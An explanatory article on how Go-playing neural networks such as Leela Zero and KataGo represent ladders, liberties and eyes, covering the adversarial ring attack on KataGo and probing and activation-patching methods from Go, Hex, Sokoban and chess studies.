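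Wu blames the training data for the network's mistakes with ladders. Strong players rarely start a ladder that fails or try to escape one that works, so a network can predict most of their moves without checking the far side of the board. Even when Wu supplied the ladder's outcome as an input, the network sometimes tried to escape a working ladder. Wu expected self-play to help, because the network's mistakes would produce examples of their consequences. Leela Zero partly supports this, since it learned to read simple ladders from self-play with ordinary convolutions and no ladder input.

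Later work on networks trained on human games fits this explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, froze two such networks and trained a small extra head on each to predict whether a laddered group would escape. The accuracy was 59.15% for a network of ten convolutional blocks and 80.01% for one in which transformer blocks replaced three of the ten. The head outputs a number between −1 and 1, and any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as wrong, which makes the test strict. Ten convolutional blocks are enough to carry information across the whole board, so limited reach can't explain the lower score.

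## Liberties, eyes and the life or death of groups

The outcome of a ladder concerns one move, even if it depends on a distant stone, but liberties and eyes belong to a whole group. If a group of 30 stones has one liberty left, all 30 are in atari, even those farthest from that liberty. A network can still store this point by point, with the same value at each of the 30 points, but information from the whole group must first reach every point.

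Information about liberties has to travel along the stones of a group. Two stones three points apart may be connected only by a winding path of 20 stones, and a liberty next to one of them helps the other only if the path is unbroken. The reach formula measures straight distance, so it can greatly overestimate the network's reach along a group.

KataGo's input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, but Leela Zero's input doesn't mark liberties. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* treats liberty counting as something Leela Zero should have learned, since a player may not normally make a move that leaves their own group without liberties. Wu pointed out that the rules in Leela Zero's training games do let players capture several of their own stones. The network therefore needs liberties only to judge which groups will survive, not to recognise legal moves.

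### Counting along a chain and around a ring

Wu compares a stack of 3 by 3 convolutions to a game of telephone, in which each point passes messages to its neighbours. A natural way to count liberties is for each stone to take the count that arrives from one side, add its own liberties and pass the sum on to the other side. Here is the result for a row of five stones:

| | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Stone 3 | Stone 4 | Stone 5 |
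|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Count from the right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After four steps, every stone has the correct total. The method also works for branching groups, because every branch ends.

A ring has no end. Suppose 16 black stones form the border of a 5 by 5 square. White stones fill the inside except for its centre, and they surround the ring on the outside except for one empty point beside the middle of each side. The ring therefore has four liberties. Number the black stones clockwise, let a(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let c(t, i) be the clockwise count that has reached stone i after t steps:

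c(t, i) = a(i − 1) + c(t − 1, i − 1)

with c(0, i) = 0. A second count, d(t, i), travels the other way, and the stone's estimate of the total is a(i) + c(t, i) + d(t, i).

The table gives this estimate at the top-left corner stone. In the broken ring, a white stone replaces the black one in the bottom-right corner. This changes no liberties, and the white stones inside remain cut off because the new stone touches them only diagonally.

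| Steps | Broken ring | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 14 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 80 | 4 | 40 |

Leela Zero's blocks contain 80 convolutions, so a network that counted this way through all of them would count 40 liberties for the ring instead of 4. Each layer has its own weights, so the network could in principle stop adding after six steps. But the stones at the ends of the broken ring need 13 steps for a full count, and by then the count at the corner of the closed ring has reached 6, so no fixed number of steps gives the right count for every shape. For a correct count, the messages would have to carry some record of where each liberty is or which part of the ring they have already covered.

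The problem affects sums but not maxima. If each stone passes on the largest value it has received, a second lap of the ring changes nothing. A network could therefore use maxima to detect whether a ring has at least one eye, but not whether it has two.

### Eyes beyond the network's reach

Wu had already tested the effect of distance in his early experiments with networks that predict human moves. In one position, the opponent ruins one of a group's two eyes, and the group has to make another to survive. An ordinary network found the saving move when the ruined eye was nearby, but not when Wu moved the threat farther away. Wu's five-block network failed in similar positions, including a capturing race, in which two groups each try to fill the other's liberties first.

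The five-block design had a 5 by 5 opening convolution, and a 3 by 3 and a 5 by 5 convolution in its policy head. Except through the pooled summary of the board, a signal could travel at most 15 points in a straight line (2 in the opening convolution, 10 in the blocks and 3 in the policy head), and less if it had to follow a bent group.

*Chain pooling* removes this limit. It gives every stone the largest value found anywhere in its group:

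g(x, y) = max f(u, v)

where (u, v) runs over all the stones connected to (x, y). With one such layer, the network suggested the saving move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected. It even worked to some extent across a gap, since the ordinary convolutions could carry the signal over it.

*Dilated convolutions* extend the reach without any knowledge of groups. They still use nine weights, but read points that lie d apart:

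out(x, y) = b + Σ w(k, i, j) × in(k, x + d × i, y + d × j)

Wu set d to 2 or 3 for 64 of the 192 channels in the first convolution of every block after the opening one. A block with d = 3 can carry a signal four points instead of two. With this change, the five-block network answered the distant threats correctly. Wu presumes that the early layers learned to detect whether stones two or three points apart are connected, which would let later layers skip the stones in between.

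These repairs had little effect on overall performance:

| Change | Effect on the loss | Effect on playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| One chain-pooling block, 32 channels | 0.010 nats worse | 292 wins in 600 games against the old network |
| Two chain-pooling blocks, 64 channels each | About 0.005 nats better | Not reported |
| Dilated convolutions | No noticeable change | 19 to 25 Elo points stronger |

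A score of 292 out of 600 is what one would expect from two equally strong players. The gain from dilation is also too small to trust, since two of Wu's identically trained networks differed by 74 points. The networks in that strength test had 14 blocks, enough for information to cross the board without dilation. Wu guessed that chain pooling was several times slower than a convolution, and dilated convolutions ran slowly on graphics processors.

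The simplest explanation for these results is that distant threats to eyes are rare. A network can misjudge them completely and still predict almost all moves well, so learning a better method would barely reduce its training loss. Chain pooling may also have made the rest of the network fit less well.

### Wu's hypothesis about large rings

Large rings are rarer still, and they are a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, even though it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around a few of the adversary's stones and connects back to itself, then surrounds this ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often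 drops only one move before the capture.

According to Wu, KataGo counts liberties or eyes by something like the message passing above. This method is correct for groups shaped like a tree but wrong for large rings. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes it as walking along the group in every direction and counting until the group ends. On a ring the walk never ends, so the network counts the same eyes and liberties two, three or four times and rates the group as safe.

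Wu bases this on edited positions. Across many of them, the misjudgement disappears if he breaks the ring, even when the stones inside remain surrounded. It makes little difference whether the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the stones inside. He also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of DeepMind's method) on positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged large rings. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it had trained against KataGo and treated both opponents as KataGo.

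Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should be harmless, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and every game provides examples. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even then the wrong method often gives the right answer, because a ring can live with *false eyes*, which are points that a group normally has to fill eventually to keep its stones connected. In a ring the stones are also connected around the other side, so the player can leave these points empty. Go players call a group that lives like this a two-headed dragon.

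Wu is over 70% confident in the general account but says details may be wrong. The edits are good evidence that the ring triggers the error. They are weaker evidence for repeated counting, since a network that had never learned to judge rings might also improve when the ring is broken. A more specific test would vary the number of liberties on a ring of fixed size. If the network is counting repeatedly, each extra liberty should raise its estimate of the group's safety more than the same liberty would on a broken ring.

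### Why eyes may be easier to find than liberties

Strong players care about *fighting liberties*, roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. So Wu thinks any liberty count found in the network is probably not the literal number of empty points beside the group.

Suppose a group has two literal liberties, one of which is an eye. An opponent's stone played at the other would be in atari unless the opponent first made a connecting move elsewhere. The opponent therefore needs three moves to capture the group, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting, and the same group might have four fighting liberties against one and six against another. If there is a ko, a whole number may not be enough to describe the group's fighting liberties. A search for a channel that holds literal liberties could therefore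 fail even in a network that handles liberties well.

Wu recommends studying eyes first. Eyes are more definite than liberties, and the network only has to count to two. The effect of overcounting should also be much clearer. If the ring of 16 stones has a single eye beside one corner, the message about it reaches the opposite corner from both sides after eight steps. The count at that corner is then two eyes, before any message has gone all the way around the ring. In the training data, groups with two eyes are alive almost whatever surrounds them, so the network should be very confident that the ring is safe. Counting eight liberties instead of four has a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die if every group around it is safe.

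KataGo's input gives another reason to look at eyes. Wu once reported that, as far as he could tell, a network's blind spots about liberty shortages disappeared when it received liberty counts as input. KataGo receives liberty counts up to three but still misjudges rings. So either the error arises while the ring has more than three liberties, or it concerns eyes or fighting liberties, which the input doesn't include.

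### Large groups without a ring

Leela Zero also misjudges groups that aren't rings. Its users collected positions in which it fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put it there. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player describes a handicap game in which version 203 estimated its winning chance at up to 90% while missing the danger of filling its own liberty. Raising the search to 10,000 steps didn't help. Wu takes such cases as a sign that these networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb, which almost always work, instead of one general method of counting.

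An earlier stage of the adversary's training also supports this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that after about 220 million training steps, the adversary attacked large groups with few liberties and surrounded them with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often lost by filling one of its last two liberties to connect two groups. Most of the groups it lost this way were not rings. However, this attack almost never worked once KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, while the later attack on rings still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million.

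So rings are an especially persistent case of a wider difficulty with large groups. Repeated counting can't explain the difficulty with groups that have no ring, because they contain no loop for a message to travel around. Those cases could arise because messages travel only a limited distance along the stones, or because the network uses rules of thumb that fail on unusual shapes.

### A transformer loses in the same way

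Wu's account combines a claim about convolutions with a claim about the rarity of large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025; details in the longer 2024 version), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the first claim by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. The transformer has 16 layers and divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. It receives the same input as KataGo and keeps KataGo's output layers, and it learned only from games against itself. With 32,768 search steps per move, it plays at about the level of the best human professionals.

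It still loses to attacks that use rings:

| Adversary | Transformer's search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained against KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| Trained further against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A hand-made position on an 11 by 11 board shows the error more directly. Black is winning, but with 512 search steps the transformer gives White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowers this to 1.7%. With 2,048 steps, the transformer evaluates even the closed ring correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

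The web page *Vision transformer*, which presents the games, concludes that convolutional layers are not the root cause. The experiment does show that the weakness can occur without them. The slow spread of information from neighbour to neighbour can't explain it, since a transformer layer connects the whole board at once and 11 points is a short distance. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would cope with rings. Convolutions may also make the problem somewhat worse. Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network for comparison, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Ju and colleagues tested their mixture of convolutional and transformer blocks on 24 games with rings, and it was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

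This result is consistent with much of Wu's hypothesis. Breaking the ring also removes the error in the transformer, so the ring still seems to be the trigger. A transformer could also learn to add up information passed along a group and make the same mistake, because nothing forces it to use its longer connections for this. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, so the result doesn't contradict a prediction of his. But it removes the reason to think that convolutions in particular lead to this mistake. The two kinds of network could still fail for different reasons, although a common cause is more likely given that an adversary trained only against KataGo won some games against the transformer.

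### More rings in the training data

If networks misjudge rings mainly because rings are rare in their training games, more examples should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and they later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw a dramatic change in the network's predictions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo version that used 1,600 search steps.

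The improvement didn't extend to all rings. After further training, the same adversary won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues later trained another adversary, which made larger and more elongated rings and beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 steps.

They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that attacked with rings, a far higher share than in ordinary training. The final adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 steps. The attacks differed in the size and position of the rings and in the shape of the stones inside, but a human who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop them all.

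This counts against the simplest version of the rarity argument, in which enough examples of rings would teach the network a correct method. KataGo seems to learn the particular kinds of ring it is trained on. Wu could still be right that a general method is hard to learn, since a few extra rules of thumb may be enough to beat the current adversary. Training a small network directly to label each group's eyes or liberties, on artificial boards full of varied rings, would distinguish between the two possibilities. Wu's networks learned ladders well when he trained them this way.

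### Two channels in layer 26

Almost all of this evidence is behavioural, meaning that it comes from changing the board or the network and observing the moves and evaluations. The main exception is a comparison of activations in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which used pairs of positions where swapping or moving one or two stones breaks a ring but hardly changes the score, the liberties, the best moves or the safety of any group. In a 40-block version of KataGo, two of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed noticeably between the paired positions, and there was no comparable difference in earlier layers.

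The same two channels changed after KataGo had trained on positions with rings. They differed less when the ring was safe anyway, and not noticeably in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. They are therefore unlikely to be responding merely to any small change on the board.

The difference in these two channels covered the entire 19 by 19 grid, including points far from the ring, which is surprising if a network stores a group's status at the group's own stones. KataGo's global pooling is one plausible reason. By layer 26, the two channels may hold a consequence of the misjudgement, such as who is winning, instead of the status of the ring. According to the paper, they may not be the root cause, since overall differences between the original network and the one trained on rings already become pronounced around layer 21.

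Nobody patched the channels, so their effect on the output is unknown. Copying their values from the broken ring into the closed one would show whether they carry the error. Repeating this in earlier layers, only at the ring's stones, could show whether the network first stores a wrong status there and then spreads it across the board.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have located liberties, eyes or group status inside KataGo or Leela Zero, and none of these has a known counterpart to the ladder signal in channel 118. Du mentioned that some researchers had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting, but expected that a rough explanation of the attack on rings would not be hard to find. The closest recent work is on chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activations into simpler features, labels each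 one by the squares where it is most active, and checks the labels against exact rules. A label usually held where its feature was active, but some labels also covered cases where the feature was inactive. This method would suit Go because a program can easily compute which stones belong to a group and how many literal liberties it has.

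## Probing for the point where information is stored

In Leela Zero, information about liberties, eyes and the status of groups may be spread over many channels, none of which shows a recognizable pattern on its own. A linear probe can find a fact stored this way because it combines many activations.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many positions, gives each one a label (for example, 1 if some stone is in atari and 0 if not) and fits the formula

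p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(i) × a(i))))

where a(i) are the activations, w(i) are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The network itself stays frozen. The result p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. If two activations are 1 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5, the sum is 1 and p is about 73%. The researcher then tests the fitted probe on new positions.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier could work out from the stones which groups are in atari, so its success would reveal little about the network. A linear probe can only add up what is already in the activations.

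### Board patterns and commentary in two Go networks

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained linear probes on two Go networks. One learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and reached the strong amateur rank of 1 kyu on the Online Go Server. The other was ELF OpenGo.

The positions came from the Go Teaching Ladder, an archive in which volunteers commented on weaker players' games move by move. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games with 458,182 comments, half of them no longer than 14 words. Some labels recorded whether a comment contained one of 30 common Go terms. For the others, a program checked the board for four patterns:

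| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wall | Four or more stones of one colour in an unbroken row or column |
| Eye | An empty area surrounded by one colour, with no enemy stones inside |
| Cut | A move that stops two enemy groups from connecting and has at least two liberties |
| Ladder | A move at a group's only liberty that leaves the group with exactly two |

The ladder rule doesn't check for a ladder breaker, so it tests whether the network represents the shape of a ladder, not whether it represents the outcome.

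For every label, they fitted a separate probe to each whole layer and to the raw board. They scored the probes by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a probe gives a higher p to a random position with the label than to a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table lists each label's score at its best layer.

| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
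|---|---|---|
| Average of the four patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of the 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Fuseki" (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Words score low mostly because of the labels. Commentators often don't mention an obvious atari, and they also discuss things that never happened in the game. The imitation network's input sorts stones by their number of liberties, so it directly shows which stones are in atari, yet the word "atari" scores only 0.69. The low scores therefore don't show that either network represents atari poorly.

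High scores also need careful interpretation. A probe could predict "fuseki" largely by counting stones, since fuseki is the opening, when the board is nearly empty. Tomlin and colleagues also tested 60 ordinary words as a control. Go terms were significantly more predictable overall, but the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, presumably because it tends to appear with certain Go concepts.

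The patterns scored highest in the early layers of both networks, as expected, because short rules can compute them from the raw board. The words scored highest in the middle to late layers, and in ELF OpenGo their scores fell again towards the end. Ladders were by far the hardest pattern to predict in both networks. They were easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them.

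### Why a whole-layer probe misses a shift

These results give the layer where each fact is easiest to read, but not the place on the board. In a layer of 256 channels, a whole-layer probe has 92,416 weights, one for every channel and position:

s = b + Σ w(k, x, y) × X(k, x, y)

Suppose ELF OpenGo stored everything one row lower, so that the new activations were Y(k, x, y) = X(k, x, y − 1). A probe with the weights v(k, x, y) = w(k, x, y − 1) would produce the same s, apart from anything lost at the bottom edge. Training would find these weights just as easily, because the usual penalty on large weights depends only on their size, not their position. The scores would therefore barely change. The same argument covers any fixed rearrangement, even one that scatters neighbouring points across the board.

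Another difficulty is that a label such as "there is an eye on this board" doesn't refer to any particular point. Even when the label is about a single point, such as "the stone at (4, 4) is in atari", the largest weights may not show where the information is stored. Activations at nearby positions are correlated, so training can divide the weight among them in many ways that work almost equally well.

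### A probe that moves across the board

To find the location, one can use the same small probe at every point and vary where it reads:

p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(k) × X(k, x + dx, y + dy))))

The probe predicts the label at (x, y) from the activations at (x + dx, y + dy). It has one weight for each of the 256 channels and a constant, all shared across points, so it can't compensate for a shift by weighting positions differently. The researcher fits one probe for each displacement, for example with dx and dy from −2 to 2, and compares the 25 scores. A peak at (0, 0) suggests that the network stores the information at the point itself, and a peak at (0, 1) suggests that it stores it one row below.

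No published study appears to have applied this test to a Go network. A hypothetical example is a 5 by 5 board with one channel, which holds a copy of the labels shifted down one row.

| Row | Labels | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Fourth | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

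The probe answers 1 wherever it reads a 1. To compare all displacements on the same points, we score only the nine inner points, whose neighbours are all on the board. The number of correct answers is:

| | dx = −1 | dx = 0 | dx = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dy = −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dy = 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| dy = 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The peak at (0, 1) correctly identifies the shift. A whole-layer probe could also get all nine right, but it would do equally well if the channel lined up with the board.

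A test should also fit a probe to each channel separately, because a network can store the same information in two places. Leela Zero stores each move's score at the move's own point in channel 166 and one row lower in channel 24. A probe that predicts likely moves from all 256 channels should therefore do well at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), and someone who expected point-by-point storage might dismiss the second peak. Testing 25 displacements takes 6,400 single-channel probes per layer, but each probe has only one weight and a constant.

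Channel 24 also provides a check on the method, because *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identified the channel's shift by reading the policy head's weights, without a probe. If the test doesn't show a peak at (0, 1) for this channel, there is no reason to trust the test's results for liberties.

### Correlated points and mixed activations

In the example, reading the channel at the wrong place, (0, 0), still gives seven correct answers, one more than always answering 0. Labels at neighbouring points tend to agree, so a probe can do fairly well one row away from the right position. This is a serious problem for the facts that matter most in Go, such as the status of a large group. If the group has 30 stones, they all have the same status, so a probe that reads one row too low usually lands on another of them and still gets the right answer.

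One remedy is to score only the points whose label differs from that of the neighbour in question. In the example, two inner points differ from the point directly above them, and these are the two that the probe at (0, 0) gets wrong. For groups, the useful points lie along the borders and on single stones. Measuring how well the label at (x + dx, y + dy) alone predicts the label at (x, y) also helps, because it shows how sharp a peak to expect. A group's status should produce a broad peak, and the location of the last move a narrow one.

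Because of the convolutions, an activation after Leela Zero's first block can depend on stones up to three points away. The 256 channels at (x, y + 1) may contain enough information about the surrounding stones for a probe to predict whether the stone at (x, y) is in atari, even if the network never computes this. A copy of the network with random weights mixes neighbouring points in much the same way, so it makes a good control. Tomlin and colleagues made this comparison for the imitation network and found that Go terms were significantly more predictable from the trained version. In a displaced test, the researcher would compare the trained network with the random copy at every displacement.

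Stone colour is the weakest label for a probe, because the input already gives it at every point. Recovering colour at offset (0, 0) in a late layer shows only that the network has kept this part of its input. A good score at offset (0, 1) would also prove little, because the first convolution already combines each point with its neighbours.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts this worry into a formula. The *floor* is the best score that some simple part of the input allows without the network, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's result becomes

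U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe adds nothing to the simple input, and a U of 1 means it recovers all the available information.

Garg applied this to Othello-GPT, a network that receives only a list of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. The floor was 0.80, the score of a classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The probe beat guessing, which scores 0.46, but did worse than the classifier that ignored flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which Garg puts at 92% of the headroom. The network does track flips, but it represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

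For stone colour in Go, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so there is no headroom and U is undefined. Atari has some headroom. Its ceiling is also 1, because the full board shows all of a group's liberties, but its floor is lower, because a small window of stones often doesn't.

A displaced test needs a separate floor for each displacement, based on the input stones around the position where the probe reads. Suppose a probe for atari scores 0.95 at (0, 0), where the nearby stones alone give 0.90, and 0.93 at (0, 1), where they give 0.80. The raw score is higher at the point itself, but U is higher one row below, at 0.65 compared with 0.5. The result depends on how large an area of stones is used for the floor, and Garg recommends reporting several baselines, each containing the last, when there is no obvious choice. For Go, these could be the single point, the 3 by 3 area around it, and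 the 7 by 7 area.

Pairs of boards would avoid much of this. In each pair, a long group has one liberty on the first board and two on the second, with the extra liberty at the group's far end, at least ten points from the stone being tested. The stone is in atari only on the first board, but everything near it is the same on both. A classifier given only the nearby stones can do no better than chance, so the floor is 0.5 at every displacement in the test.

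### Checking probes against behaviour

A probe that scores well above its floor may still read information that the network never uses. Lovering, Forde and colleagues therefore combined probes with tests of play in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They tested nine concepts, all small patterns that Hex players learn, such as the *bridge*, two pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them.

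For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. The boards without it had the same pieces, but the pattern's pieces were moved to random places so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. As a further control, they moved every cell to a new place, in the same way on each board, and trained another probe on the network's response to these scrambled boards. They subtracted this probe's accuracy from that of the original probe. Two ladder patterns were so easy to detect even on scrambled boards that little of their score remained.

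A whole-layer probe can adjust to any fixed rearrangement of the board, so probes trained on the raw board would have reached the same accuracy whether or not it was scrambled. In the scrambling control, the accuracies differ in deeper layers only because the network has learned to process real Hex positions.

In the tests of play, the network would lose unless it used the pattern. By the end of training, it could win with all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The probes also scored lower on these cells. Play usually improved before the probe scores did, and Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept before the network learns it.

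They acknowledge that they didn't show that an error in recognising a pattern causes an error in play. They also couldn't have looked for displaced storage, because the network takes the board as a flat list of cells and so has no grid in its layers. It has to learn which cells are neighbours, and its first-layer weights came to reflect this only in the second half of training.

A matching test for atari in Go would use positions where capturing a particular group is clearly the best move. If a probe finds the atari but the network doesn't capture, the information is present but has no effect on the move.

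### Windows of different sizes in Sokoban

Two studies of convolutional networks that play Sokoban come closest to the displaced test. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the same small probe to every square of an 8 by 8 grid to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They compared a probe that reads only the square with one that reads the 3 by 3 area around it, and trained both kinds of probe on the raw input as a baseline.

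The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five answers (four directions and "never"). F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaging over the answers keeps the common "never" from dominating the score.

| Source | One square | 3 by 3 area |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
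| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The wider window helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes of the network. Windows of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares also bring little improvement. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

This is right for most of the information, but the wider window still gives a noticeable gain. In layers 1 and 3, it roughly halves the distance to a perfect score, from 0.13 to 0.06. The gain also depends on the direction of the push. In layer 1, the score for upward pushes rises from 0.80 to 0.92, while the score for pushes to the left rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. The network may store some directions partly on a neighbouring square, or the neighbours may simply help the probe correct its mistakes, since the squares of a planned path are connected. A window that includes the centre can't distinguish these explanations,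 but probes that each read a single neighbouring square could.

Bush and colleagues also showed that the agent uses the information the probes detect. They added the probe's weights for a given answer to the activations at chosen squares, to make the agent abandon a short route for a longer one. In layer 3, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Adding random weights of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. Repeating the experiment with every change shifted by one square would show how much the exact location matters.

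Bush and colleagues' network appears to keep most facts in place, whereas 71 of 96 channels are displaced in the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. The displacement may come from that network's 4 by 4 convolution windows, since Bush and colleagues' network has only 3 by 3 convolutions. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks also had different inputs and very different amounts of training.

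### Reading channels directly

Taufeeque and colleagues found the offsets by running a probe in reverse, predicting each channel's activations from 17 facts about the level and choosing among 25 displacements. As a rough baseline, they also ran the fit without any facts about future moves. For channels that track box movement, this lowered the average correlation from 0.66 to 0.21, so these channels hold much more than the current position of the boxes.

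A program then tried to predict future moves from one channel at a time, at different offsets, in four more networks of the same design, each trained separately. It kept the channels with an AUC above 0.95. This is almost the same as the displaced test, but with single channels. The offsets in these networks could also test the explanation based on 4 by 4 windows. If that explanation is right, most of the offsets should again point up and to the left.

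Once they knew what the channels meant, Taufeeque and colleagues compared how well the channels and earlier probes could be used to control the agent. In 10,000 moves, they changed the activations to make the agent take an action other than the one it had chosen, and counted how often this worked.

| Information changed | Using channels | Using a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
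| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The difference for boxes is small, and the margins of error overlap. The difference for the agent's own movement is large, although even the channels work only about half the time. This is partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes fitting the probes by logistic regression and choosing the settings with the highest F1 score on held-out data. This method makes such weights likely, because a channel can raise the score whether or not the network uses it. If half of a probe's weight falls on channels that don't affect the move, half of any change made with that probe has no effect.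 A displaced probe on a Go network would have the same weakness, so its peak would show where a fact can be read, which may not be where the network uses it.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching can test directly where information is stored if the researcher patches the activations of one square at a time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* did this in the transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, using 22,500 puzzles, each paired with an altered board with a different best move. It replaced the activations of a single square in a single layer with those from the altered board and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move.

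In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The important location changed with depth, from the altered square in early layers to the second move's landing square, and then to the first move's. The effect was weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

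The chess network computes each move's score only from the squares where the move starts and ends, so its architecture favors storing information about the move there. Leela Zero's policy head can use any point on the board to score any move, so the chess result doesn't carry over to it.

The pairs of boards with a distant liberty would suit the same experiment in Leela Zero. A researcher could copy the activations at the tested stone from the board where its group is in atari to the board where it isn't, then do the same one row below, and measure the change in the capturing move's score each time. The group's other stones may hold the same information, so patching one position might have little effect. In that case, the researcher could patch the positions of all the group's stones together, and then the same set of positions moved down one row. If the second patch had the larger effect,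 Leela Zero would be storing the atari one row too low.
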